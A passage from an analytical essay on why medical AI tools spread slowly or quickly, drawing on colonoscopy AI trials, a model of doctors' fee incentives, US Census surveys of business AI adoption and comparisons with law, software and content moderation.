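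Tools that required fewer changes from their adopters tended to spread faster. Scribes and chatbots run on a phone or inside software the doctor already has, and CAD marked images that the clinic was already taking. In all the fast cases, a professional could also overrule the software, and the software didn't reduce the income of whoever decided to use it. The eye exam didn't reduce that income either, yet it spread slowly, so protecting doctors' income may be necessary for fast adoption but isn't enough.

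Six cases can't prove much by themselves, because the tools differ in many ways. We can learn more from comparisons in which only one or two conditions change. American clinics barely used CAD until Medicare paid for it, and the software had not suddenly improved. Epic's first sepsis model did the same job as TREWS and was weaker, but it came with the hospital's record system and reached far more hospitals.

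Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), in *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"*, help explain why the supplier matters so much. Their team, which builds medical AI at Duke University's health system, once estimated that installing one model at one institution cost nearly $220,000. Hospitals customise their record systems heavily, so an outside developer has to match up the data again at every site. The company that made the record system has less of this work to do. Sendak and colleagues add that a sepsis tool can lose a hospital money if insurers pay it for each service, because the hospital can't bill for treating a complication that the tool prevented.

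### Topol's paradox

Eric Topol finds it paradoxical that AI-assisted colonoscopy still isn't standard practice after 44 randomised trials, while 72% of American doctors use generative AI with very little evidence that it improves anyone's health. In another essay, *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), he calls the uptake of note-writing software "remarkably fast".

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a thin tube with a camera through the bowel to look for small growths called polyps. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The AI analyzes the video and highlights anything that looks like a polyp. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with low rates are more likely to develop bowel cancer later.

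The 44 trials included more than 30,000 patients. Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues report the pooled results and a computer simulation of the following ten years in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy.

| | Without AI | With AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma found | 36.7% | 44.7% | Trials |
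| Patients with an advanced growth found | 11.5% | 12.7% | Trials |
| Patients with a non-neoplastic polyp found | 28.8% | 34.0% | Trials |
| Bowel cancers per 10,000 people | 82 | 71 | Simulation |
| Deaths from bowel cancer per 10,000 people | 15 | 13 | Simulation |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies per 10,000 | 2,645 | 3,280 | Simulation |

In the trials, doctors found more polyps with AI, but none of the trials measured whether fewer people developed bowel cancer or died of it. The figure of 11 fewer cancers comes from assuming that a higher detection rate protects patients equally whether it comes from AI or from a more skilled doctor. Even with that assumption, the plausible range is from 35 fewer cancers to 17 more. On the central estimates, about 58 extra people need follow-up for each cancer avoided.

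Most of the additional adenomas found with AI are small, and small ones are less likely to become cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, describes a pooled analysis of 48 trials in which no AI system significantly increased detection of advanced adenomas. Topol's claim that the trials "consistently" favour AI is also too strong. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with AI and 37.7% without. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan, found a clear gain only in one subgroup. That gain came from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up.

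Three expert panels drew on the same joint review of this evidence and reached different conclusions. The European panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour of AI. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation, and a panel working with the medical journal *The BMJ* recommended against it, according to The Hospitalist (2025). A hospital that hasn't bought the software is therefore not going against an expert consensus.

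The one hint of fewer cancers comes from an analysis of American health records, described in GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026), that compared colonoscopies from 2015–2019 with ones from 2022–2025. Cancers diagnosed between 6 and 36 months after the examination fell from 0.21% of patients to 0.11%. But the analysis compared periods, not patients examined with and without AI, and Muhammad Ali Butt, who led it, says it shows an association rather than causation. People examined in 2024 or 2025 had also not reached the end of the 36 months, so some of their cancers may not have been diagnosed yet. The records also undercount adenomas, showing them in 1.8% and 3.6% of patients in the two periods, whereas trials find them in more than a third.

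The other half of Topol's complaint, that hospitals neglect the software, is only partly right. The Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, gave colonoscopy AI to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 that did not receive it. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% with the AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% without it, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The number of cancers found did not clearly differ. The VA then decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

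Other American hospitals have been slower. *Training future endoscopists* (Herman, Dominitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey that asked trainee gastroenterologists where they could use colonoscopy AI. Of the 61 trainees who had it at some site, 98% of those who worked at a VA hospital could use it there, compared with 40% at university hospitals and 24% at community hospitals. The shares among all trainees are probably lower, because the question left out those with no access anywhere.

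Payment may explain part of that difference. The VA has its own budget and can buy equipment for its whole network at once. Elsewhere in the United States, Medicare has no general payment for colonoscopy AI, and hospitals mostly absorb the cost (Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas, 2026, *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*). Japan pays for it nationally, so use there would be a good test of how much payment matters.

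Most of the language-model use behind the 72% is for reading and writing, not diagnosis. Topol accepts that many common uses are easy to justify because they extend an ordinary web search, and he asks for proof mainly where AI affects diagnosis or treatment. A doctor doesn't need a ten-year cancer study before asking for a summary of a paper, so the two halves of the paradox need different amounts of evidence.

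Topol is right that a tool can go unused despite strong evidence or be adopted on weak evidence. But colonoscopy is a poor example of a proven benefit that hospitals ignore. The same essay also counts software that finds early pancreatic cancer on scans as a missed opportunity, though the study behind it was published only the week before. The eye exam is a better example, although the evidence for it is about accuracy and attendance rather than eyesight.

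### How better AI can lose doctors' support

Topol's examples leave open whether doctors resist tools that threaten their fees. Fooken and colleagues published a mathematical model of this in November 2026. It concerns doctors who earn a fee for each review, meaning a professional's interpretation and written report. AI can save them time on parts of that work, or it can do the whole review and remove the fee. For AI of capability *q*, the providers' gain per case is:

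s(q) = B(q) − θx(q)

*B(q)* is the savings providers keep when AI helps with their work. *x(q)* is the number of paid reviews per case they lose to AI, and *θ* is what they earn on each review minus the value of the doctor's time. Providers support the AI when *s* is positive and oppose it when *s* is negative.

In the worked example, reports vary in difficulty along a bell curve, and *q* = 0 means AI good enough to help with half of them. Doing a report alone takes more capability than helping with it, by an amount *δ*. With Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value:

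B(q) = bΦ(q) and x(q) = eΦ(q − δ)

Fooken and colleagues set *b* = 1/4, *e* = 1, *δ* = 1 and *θ* = 1/2. With a fee of $100, a review then earns the provider $50 after allowing for the doctor's time, AI help saves $25, and AI could eventually replace the one report in each case.

| Capability *q* | Reports AI can help with | Reports AI can do alone | Savings kept per case | Income lost per case | Provider gain per case |
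|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2% | $3.97 | $1.14 | $2.83 |
| −0.19 | 42% | 12% | $10.59 | $5.82 | $4.77 |
| 0.69 | 75% | 38% | $18.84 | $18.84 | $0 |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | $21.03 | $25.00 | −$3.97 |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | $24.43 | $42.07 | −$17.64 |

The gain peaks where a small improvement in AI adds as much in savings as it removes in income. If φ is the height of the bell curve, this happens when ¼φ(q) = ½φ(q − 1), which simplifies to e^(½ − q) = 2, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. So *q* = ½ − ln 2, or about −0.19. Up to that point, AI mostly helps with reports that doctors still write and bill for. Beyond it, each improvement removes more of providers' income than it adds in savings. At about 0.69 the total gain turns negative, so better AI alone has turned the doctors from supporters into opponents.

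Their opposition affects patients if they can influence whoever decides on coverage, such as Medicare or a private insurer. In the model, that decision-maker weighs the value to patients against the gain or loss to providers, with weight *λ* on patients. It stops extending AI to new cases when the next one would still be worth −*s*/*λ* to patients, which leaves a gap between the adoption patients want and what they get. With *λ* = ¾, patients forgo about $5 of value on the next case at *q* = 1 and $24 at *q* = 2.

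Adoption can fall as a result. With the other values that Fooken and colleagues use for illustration, raising *q* from 1 to 2 increases the share of cases that AI should handle for the best patient outcomes from 48% to 52%, but actual adoption drops from 46% to 40%. As AI improves further, adoption eventually rises again, but the gap between the best share and actual adoption keeps growing. At *q* = 4, the best share for patients is 57% and actual adoption is still about 40%.

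These figures assume that an independent body decides how many AI results a doctor must review. If the same influenced payer also decides this, it can compensate doctors by requiring reviews that patients wouldn't choose to pay for. In the example, it requires one such review for every six cases. Adoption then falls short of what is best for patients only once *q* passes about 1.01, rather than 0.69, but patients pay for the extra reviews through taxes and premiums.

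The pattern assumes that lost income eventually outweighs savings. If AI help saved more than $50 a case, doctors would never turn against it. It also assumes that fees stay fixed as AI improves, everyone knows how good the AI is, providers act as a single group, and the practice keeps the $25 even when AI works alone. If someone else keeps that money, opposition starts much earlier, at *q* = 0.07. The gap can also narrow if better AI spreads quickly into complicated cases, where it still needs a doctor's help and doctors therefore lose fewer fees.

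How doctors are paid matters most. A provider who gets a fixed payment per case earns nothing extra from a review and saves time when AI does it, so the model predicts that such a provider won't oppose AI. Danish hospital doctors are salaried, so radiologists there don't directly lose a fee when AI replaces a reading. Denmark uses AI to replace mammogram readings, which is consistent with the prediction, but a shortage of radiologists would explain this equally well.

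Fooken and colleagues say they do not attribute motives to anyone's decisions. They collected no new data, and the numbers in the example are not estimates from real clinics. They support the assumption that doctors influence policy by citing evidence that medical specialties with closer ties to the committee that advises Medicare on fees get higher prices.

CAD fits the model well. It left every paid reading in place and added a fee, and the model predicts more adoption than is good for patients when providers gain. The model also fits a 2020 letter to the FDA in which radiologists' professional bodies supported assistive AI but opposed software that would let normal scans bypass a radiologist. It poorly explains the slow uptake of the eye exam, which displaces little paid work. It also doesn't explain the slow uptake of colonoscopy AI, which replaces none of the doctor's paid work and leads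 to more follow-up examinations. For both tools, the cost of equipment and the lack of an adequate payment seem likelier reasons.

### Other reasons to keep a doctor in the loop

The radiologists' letter gave a different reason for caution, that AI's performance might vary from one hospital to another. CheXNet's results at unfamiliar hospitals and the first Epic model's results in Michigan show that this worry was reasonable. Some reviews that look like protection for doctors' fees are therefore good for patients. Fooken and colleagues allow for this by counting a review's safety value as part of what patients want, and treating only the reviews beyond that as excessive. In practice nobody knows where that line is, so an outsider can't easily tell caution from self-interest.

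Liability gives even a salaried doctor a reason to hold back. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, courts still judge clinicians by the existing standard of care, and relying on AI gives them only limited protection if the patient does badly. A doctor who ignores a correct AI warning but follows normal practice may be safer in court than one who departs from normal practice on the AI's advice. This would discourage doctors from acting on surprising advice, where AI could help most. Liability deters doctors much less from using an AI scribe, because they can correct its draft. If enough doctors come to rely on a tool, using it may become part of the standard of care, and doctors could then face legal risk for not using it.

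Demand may also be lower because doctors don't work well with AI. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' judgments on average, and hospitals have little reason to buy AI assistance without such an improvement. But the same finding strengthens the case for letting AI read some scans alone, so it can't by itself explain opposition to autonomous AI.

If uncertainty about performance is the main cause of resistance, good trials at many hospitals should weaken it everywhere. If fees are the main cause, resistance should grow as AI improves, and be stronger where doctors are paid per review than where they are salaried. Nobody has yet compared the same autonomous tool under both kinds of payment.

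### What would remove each cause

Better AI would remove the delays caused by tools that weren't good enough, such as false sepsis alarms, chest X-ray software that fails at a new hospital, programs that answer only one question about a scan, and eye exams that reject usable photographs. Part of the hesitation over AI in colonoscopy also comes from the tools' limits. Shahnaz Sultan, a co-author of the American guideline, says that at present "AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions" and calls this "version 1.0", according to Patient Care Online (2025). Software that found the polyps doctors miss might change the guideline panels' minds.

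Money and rules can remove other causes of delay. Medicare's fee made CAD common, and a central purchase gave every VA facility colonoscopy AI. Most radiology software still has no such fee. Late in 2025, only one of the newer AI services had a permanent American billing code, with a second about to follow, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind*. The main reason was that most vendors had not run studies showing a clear benefit to patients.

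A code doesn't guarantee payment either. Morton reports in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* that Medicare accepted 47% of radiologists' claims for 23 AI services between 2018 and 2023, but 32% in 2023. One type of heart scan analysis made up 91% of the accepted claims. Payers could also change what they reward. American billing codes already distinguish assistive, augmentative and autonomous AI, and sharper definitions take effect in January 2027, according to the AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*. Paying doctors by salary or per case would remove the incentive in Fooken and colleagues' model, whereas better AI would strengthen it. Requirements that a physician read every scan could also be removed, but doing so before autonomous software is proven would reduce delay and increase risk.

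The work around the software changes slowly, even with better AI or a new fee. Someone has to fit the software to each hospital's records, take the eye photographs, answer the alerts and see the patients it refers. A fee helps pay for staff, but a clinic still has to find and train them. Sendak and colleagues say the tools they have installed are not "turn-key" and take considerable effort from people in several professions. Some of this work may be easier than it looks, since a short training course seems to help doctors use chatbots.

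Proof of benefit is slow because cancers take years to appear. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service on treatments and devices, has responded by letting hospitals use some tools before the final proof is in. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) allows them to use six colonoscopy tools for four years while the makers collect evidence on, among other things, later cancers. The VA went further and bought the devices outright. Jason Dominitz, who directs its bowel cancer screening programme, says it isn't yet certain that finding more adenomas will mean fewer cancers or deaths. The VA may have adopted a useful tool years early or repeated what Medicare did with CAD.

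## How far other sectors share medicine's obstacles

Medicine can stand in for the rest of the economy only if other sectors face similar obstacles. American surveys give conflicting results on whether medicine is slower than other sectors to adopt AI, mostly because they count different things.

### Health care among other businesses

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, whether they have recently used AI. Nguyen, Whaley and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector*, analysed the answers from September 2023 to May 2025. In 2025, 8.3% of health care firms used AI, compared with 11.6% in finance and insurance, 15.1% in education, 19.2% in professional and technical services and 23.2% in information services.

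Health care's use of AI was probably close to the average for all businesses. It seems to lag because those four sectors are among the heaviest users. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of all businesses using AI grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which means it rose from about 5.7% to 9.6%. Health care's 8.3% lies between the two.

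It is still close to the average. The table shows the share of businesses that told the U.S. Census Bureau, between 19 April and 3 May 2026, that they had used AI in the two weeks up to 19 April. The health care figure, which includes social assistance such as child care, comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The others come from the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*.

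| Sector | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9% |
| All businesses | 19.8% |
| Retail | About 14% |

By early December 2026, 25.0% of all businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms were using AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The overall share was 2.3 points higher than businesses had forecast six months earlier.

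*AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of businesses in construction, transport, agriculture, and accommodation and food used AI in the spring. Builders, for example, can use a chatbot without FDA clearance or objections from a malpractice insurer. Among businesses with no plans to use AI, the most common reason was that it didn't apply to their work, while about 20% had safety concerns. The kind of work a sector does seems to affect its use of AI more than the amount of regulation does.

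These figures are a poor guide to hospitals. Most of the health care firms in the survey are small practices, and a hospital group counts as one firm, just as a two-person dental practice does. The Census Bureau withholds its separate estimate for hospitals to protect confidentiality.

### A change of wording

The share of health care businesses that reported using AI rose from 8.3% to more than 20% within about a year, but much of that increase came from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and after that it asked about "any of its business functions". A dental practice that used a chatbot only to write advertisements would have correctly answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

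The change affected some sectors more than others. Allen found that the share rose by 47% in professional services, to about 33%, and by 159% in manufacturing, to about 12%. Health care's first figure under the new question was 18.1%, more than double its level in early 2025. Real growth over the summer explains some of that increase, but health care firms probably also use a lot of AI for advertising, billing and office work rather than for treating patients. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that sales and marketing was the most common use across all businesses, at 52% of those with AI. A high figure on the new question is therefore weak evidence that clinics use AI for diagnosis.

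The Census Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new term would affect the answers. In the first survey to use it, health care's share fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, while the share for all businesses barely moved. The fall may be chance, since health care's share had previously jumped by three points between surveys.

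### Firms and workers

Workers report far more AI use than firms do. In March 2026, when about 19% of businesses said they used AI, 55% of workers said in another Census survey that they had used it for at least one of 11 work tasks, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026).

Much of the difference comes from firm size. The next table combines Allen's figures on where Americans work with the average adoption rates Willison charted for July to October 2026.

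| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | About 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

About 23% of firms use AI. Weighting the same answers by firms' staff numbers raises the figure to about 34%, because more than half of workers are at the few large firms that use AI most.

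Some of the remaining difference comes from people who use a chatbot at work even though their employer hasn't adopted one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms said they used it in a business function. Other sources count different groups. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but the data come from Ramp, a payments company whose customers are not typical American businesses.

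Health care appears further behind other sectors in surveys of workers than in surveys of firms. In the March 2026 survey, about one in three health care workers had used AI at work in the previous week, compared with 41% of other workers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). The gap widened to 12 points after adjusting for age, education and income. Only about 10% of the people invited took part, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction makes sense. A clinic counts as a user in a survey of firms if one doctor has an AI scribe, even though its nurses and care assistants may spend the whole day with patients without using AI.

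Doctors use AI more often than the people they work with. In *Health Care Professionals’ Perceptions of AI in Clinical Practice*, 24.9% of physicians used AI every day, compared with 8.1% of other health care staff. *Artificial Intelligence Use Among Health Care Professionals* reports that 75.8% of its 524 British and American participants had used AI at work within 30 days, but they came from a website that pays people to answer surveys and are probably more comfortable with software than most nurses.

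On balance, American health care adopts AI about as fast as the average sector and more slowly than information or finance. This conflicts with the common view that medicine is an extreme case, but that view is mostly about AI in clinical decisions, which the business surveys hardly measure.

### Software, law and content moderation

Three other kinds of work help show which of medicine's obstacles matter. Programming has few of them, law has several, and content moderation (removing posts that break an online platform's rules) has almost none.

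| | Medicine | Software | Law | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence needed to do the work | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Who answers for errors | Usually the clinician | Contracts often limit the maker's liability | The lawyer who signs | US law largely shields the platform |
| Does a third party pay? | Usually | No | Sometimes | No |
| Cost of a typical serious error | Injury or death | A fault to repair, sometimes an outage | A lost case or a fine | A harmful post stays up or a harmless one disappears |
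| Can professionals block the tool? | Often | Rarely | Often | No |
| Data | Scattered among hospitals | In the firm's own code | Public rulings, confidential client files | Held by the platform |
| Ways to check the output | Often slow | Run the program | Look up the citations | Review a sample |

Most code is much easier to test than a sepsis alert. Software developers can check much of what AI gives them in minutes by running the program and using automated tests to see whether it still does what it did before. They can usually undo a bad change. Some software is harder to check or fix. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which had nothing to do with AI, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals.

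Developers have adopted AI quickly. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, about half of professional developers used AI tools every day. Allen puts daily use of generative AI among all American workers at 12% in November 2025. Organisations have moved more slowly than their programmers. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that about two in ten organisations are using coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, beyond the trial stage. Nearly a third have decided against buying a piece of software because they could build it themselves with such tools.

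The measured gains from early coding tools were mixed. In experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, those with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so neither result reflects what they can do now. The programmers' mistake about their own speed matters more here, because most evidence on productivity in other sectors comes from people's own estimates.

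Lawyers, like doctors, need a licence and can be sued for bad advice. Like doctors paid per reading, they also have a financial reason to avoid AI, since a firm that bills by the hour earns less if the work takes half the time. Yet the American Bar Association found that the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. It rose despite a widely reported case in June 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court rulings ChatGPT had made up.

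The Census figures can't show whether lawyers have kept up that pace, because they group lawyers with accountants, engineers and computer services firms. Garcia Luna notes that businesses of all kinds use AI less for legal and compliance work than for marketing, and suggests that liability may be the reason. Lawyers' own adoption suggests that liability limits which tasks they give to AI more than whether they use it at all. A lawyer can check each citation in a draft before signing it, much as a doctor corrects a scribe's note.

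The benefits of legal AI have barely been tested outside experiments. In a 2025 study, Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without AI. The students worked much faster with AI on most tasks, and often did better work. But these were set tasks, like the written cases on which researchers tested doctors using GPT-4, and they don't show whether clients win more often or pay less.

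Content moderation shows how fast even the AI of the 2010s could spread. Facebook's software found about 24% of the hate speech the company removed at the end of 2017, the year CheXNet appeared. By 2021 it found more than 97%. TikTok said in 2025 that automation identified and took down over 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. Much of this AI is autonomous, and it uses the same family of methods as the X-ray programs that hospitals were still hesitating to use. A platform can't pay people to read everything its users post, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to let software delete a post.

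Platforms accept error rates that a hospital would not. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might be mistakes. It stopped automatic enforcement for less serious violations and began waiting for someone to report a post before acting. The 97% is also a share of only the posts Facebook removed, so it leaves out those the software missed. An internal estimate leaked in 2021 suggested that the removed posts accounted for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech on the platform.

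These sectors suggest that adoption speeds up more when errors do little harm and people control their own decisions than when no licence is required. They don't show that fast adoption is beneficial.

### Productivity and profits

Businesses that use AI mostly report little effect on their results so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had not changed productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect on employment.

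McKinsey's August 2026 survey found similar results. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year before. Over the same period, the share scaling AI across the organisation rose from 38% to 44%. About 6% reported a large effect. Their organisations were more likely to have redesigned work around AI, much as factory owners eventually redesigned theirs around electricity, but the large effect may simply reflect better management.

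Individuals are more positive, and 80% of them in the same survey said AI had made them more productive. About a third of workers who had used AI in the previous week said they had finished tasks one to two hours faster (Stepler 2026, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*). Some of these workers may be too optimistic, as METR's programmers were. People can also save time without their employer earning more. Ambient scribes saved clinicians time on notes, for example, but the clinicians seem to have spent some of that time on other tasks.

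AI use is also still too light to have much effect. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey who reported their own AI use averaged 1.5 hours a week. If AI saves a quarter of that time, as Narayanan assumed in estimating productivity, they save about 22 minutes, or just under 1% of a 40-hour week. A manager is unlikely to notice such a small gain in sales per employee, because prices and demand can move that figure by much more in a single year. Some of the 89% may therefore have small gains that they can't see.

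Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a survey of workers in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most cases fewer than half of the workers who do a task use AI for it. Clerical and administrative workers use it less than predicted from the content of their jobs. Bick and colleagues think compliance rules, privacy and modest technical skills may hold these workers back, and hospitals face the same obstacles.

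The national figures show more spending on AI than results from it. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP, and concludes that AI looks more like a capital expenditure boom than a productivity revolution. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, a small number for an economy of that size, though the count excludes jobs that firms chose not to fill.

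The benefit gap is not peculiar to medicine. Office workers can adopt a chatbot without a regulator, an insurer or a new billing code, yet their firms still struggle to find the gain in their accounts. Like the Kenyan chatbot trial, this supports the normal-technology thesis that benefit lags behind use. It does not yet show that the lag lasts decades, because most firms had hardly begun to use AI three years ago. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and American executives expect 2.25%. If it does, the gap will have been short for many firms. But McKinsey found that the share of organisations reporting a profit from AI stayed at 37% after a year of wider use, which is a reason to doubt those forecasts.

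### Two biases in the medical example

Medicine's benefit gap comes partly from its high standards of proof. Researchers test whether sepsis software saves lives, and journals publish the results even when it doesn't. No one randomly assigns lawsuits to firms with and without a chatbot to see which clients do better. If legal AI did nothing for clients, lawyers might still use it for years because it saves them time. By the looser standard of whether users benefit, ambient scribes are already a success, since doctors like them and hospitals earn more, and a gap appears only when someone measures patients' health.

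Correcting for this bias makes medicine look more typical and suggests that other sectors have unmeasured benefit gaps, but it doesn't show how large they are. Some of those sectors may also have unmeasured benefits, such as when a small business gets a usable contract without paying for a lawyer.

Medicine is also a popular example because people already know that AI spread slowly there, and choosing a case after seeing the result makes long delays look more common than they are. Hinton's forecast about radiologists, for instance, is famous because it failed. In content moderation, software took over most of the detection in the four years after 2017, and someone who had chosen that case might have concluded that institutions do little to slow AI down.

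Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial defence, because they give a reason to expect slow adoption in medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm. But that reason makes medicine evidence about high-stakes work, not about the whole economy. Data covering every sector avoid the selection problem, and they show that adoption in 2026 ranges from under 10% of businesses in some sectors to over 60% in others. Given both biases, medicine is a poor guide to how long other sectors will take to adopt AI, but a better guide to how long they may then wait to benefit from it.

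### Electricity and the personal computer

The history of electric motors gives a rough idea of how long that wait can be. In 1899 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David. They reached about half around 1920, and the great rise in factory productivity came in the decade after that. Part of the delay arose because many owners waited for their existing buildings and steam engines to wear out before rebuilding.

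Personal computers spread faster. IBM released its first one in 1981, and by 1984 about a quarter of American workers used a computer of some kind at work. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 14 years after IBM's first model.

Generative AI has spread quickly. Brookings, a think tank, cites an estimate by Bick, Blandin and Deming that 39.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. By November 2025, about 41% of workers used it for their jobs, according to Allen. On this measure, AI is ahead of where the personal computer was at the same age.

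Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons ignore hours of use and cost. The first IBM PC cost $1,565 (more than $5,000 in today's money) without a screen or disk drive, so a firm that bought one generally meant to use it. A worker can try a chatbot for free and count as a user after one question. Allen cites a survey of executives in which 35% used AI for up to an hour a week. Many of the clerks with computers on their desks in 1984 would have used them for most of the day.

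The objection is fair as a criticism of adoption counts, but AI's low price also removes a source of delay. Factory owners had to replace machinery and offices had to buy computers, while most people can use AI on a device they already own. Organisations still need time to change how they work, and we can't tell from the older cases how much of the delay came from that and how much from paying for the equipment. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026. When the IBM PC was four years old, nobody could find its effect in the productivity statistics either, and people could infer very little from that about what would happen ten years later.

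## Whether more capable AI would spread faster

The medical tools that spread slowly were far less capable than the AI that forecasters now argue about. Anyone who predicts from their history how fast AI will spread assumes that whatever delayed a sepsis alert or an eye exam would also delay much better AI. Scott Alexander rejects that assumption in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project. Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor have answered only some of his points, because they think most of his reply doesn't address their argument.

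### Relics of the 2010s

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, predict especially slow change in high-stakes work. Part of their evidence was a list of about 50 uses of algorithms to predict people's behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical methods. They concluded that adoption in such work trails invention by decades, largely because of safety, and gave Epic's first sepsis model as an example.

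Alexander replies that these programs dominated the debate only because the AI of the 2010s could do little else. He says a hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold long meetings, pay a company millions, hire people to connect the software to its records and send its doctors to training sessions. He argues that a chatbot needs none of this because it is general enough to fit into a job much as a human assistant would.

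The sepsis case only partly supports him. Epic's first model was a weak product, so its failure is weak evidence of how a good one would spread. But hundreds of hospitals installed it quickly instead of agonising over it. His description fits TREWS better, since that system comes from a second supplier.

The eye exam is harder for Alexander's argument to explain. It is also a product of the 2010s, but it worked on live patients and still stayed rare. A far better model reading the same photographs would need the same camera and operator. Ambient scribes and chatbots fit his argument well, because the advance that made them capable also made them easy to adopt: a general model can work from ordinary speech and text. Better AI may therefore spread faster when it makes a different kind of product possible, but making an old product more accurate may hardly speed its spread.

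### Doctors who did not ask permission

Alexander's main medical evidence is his claim that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which he says matches what he sees as a doctor in the San Francisco area. The figure is far too high for the whole profession because it covers only doctors who already used such chatbots. But he is right that doctors started using these tools without waiting for their hospitals.

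Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that releasing AI tools does not mean people adopt them, and that serious use was barely growing. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. They consider this a sensible use, because even unreliable AI can help catch errors.

Newer figures weaken that reply. By early 2026, 17% of doctors used AI for help with diagnosis, so over two years the share had grown by about 2.5 percentage points a year rather than one point a year. At that pace it would still take until about 2039 to reach half of all doctors, though adoption seldom follows a straight line. The share who used AI to summarise research tripled over the same two years, so Alexander and his opponents can each cite a task for which adoption grew at the speed they expected.

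He also doubts that hours of use are a good measure of importance. He points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could take a major policy from a chatbot in one session. A doctor could likewise change a treatment after asking one question. But in the Kenyan trial, mostly sound advice at every visit did not measurably improve patients' health. For brief use to matter much, the advice would often have to do more good than it did there.

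### The boldest adopters

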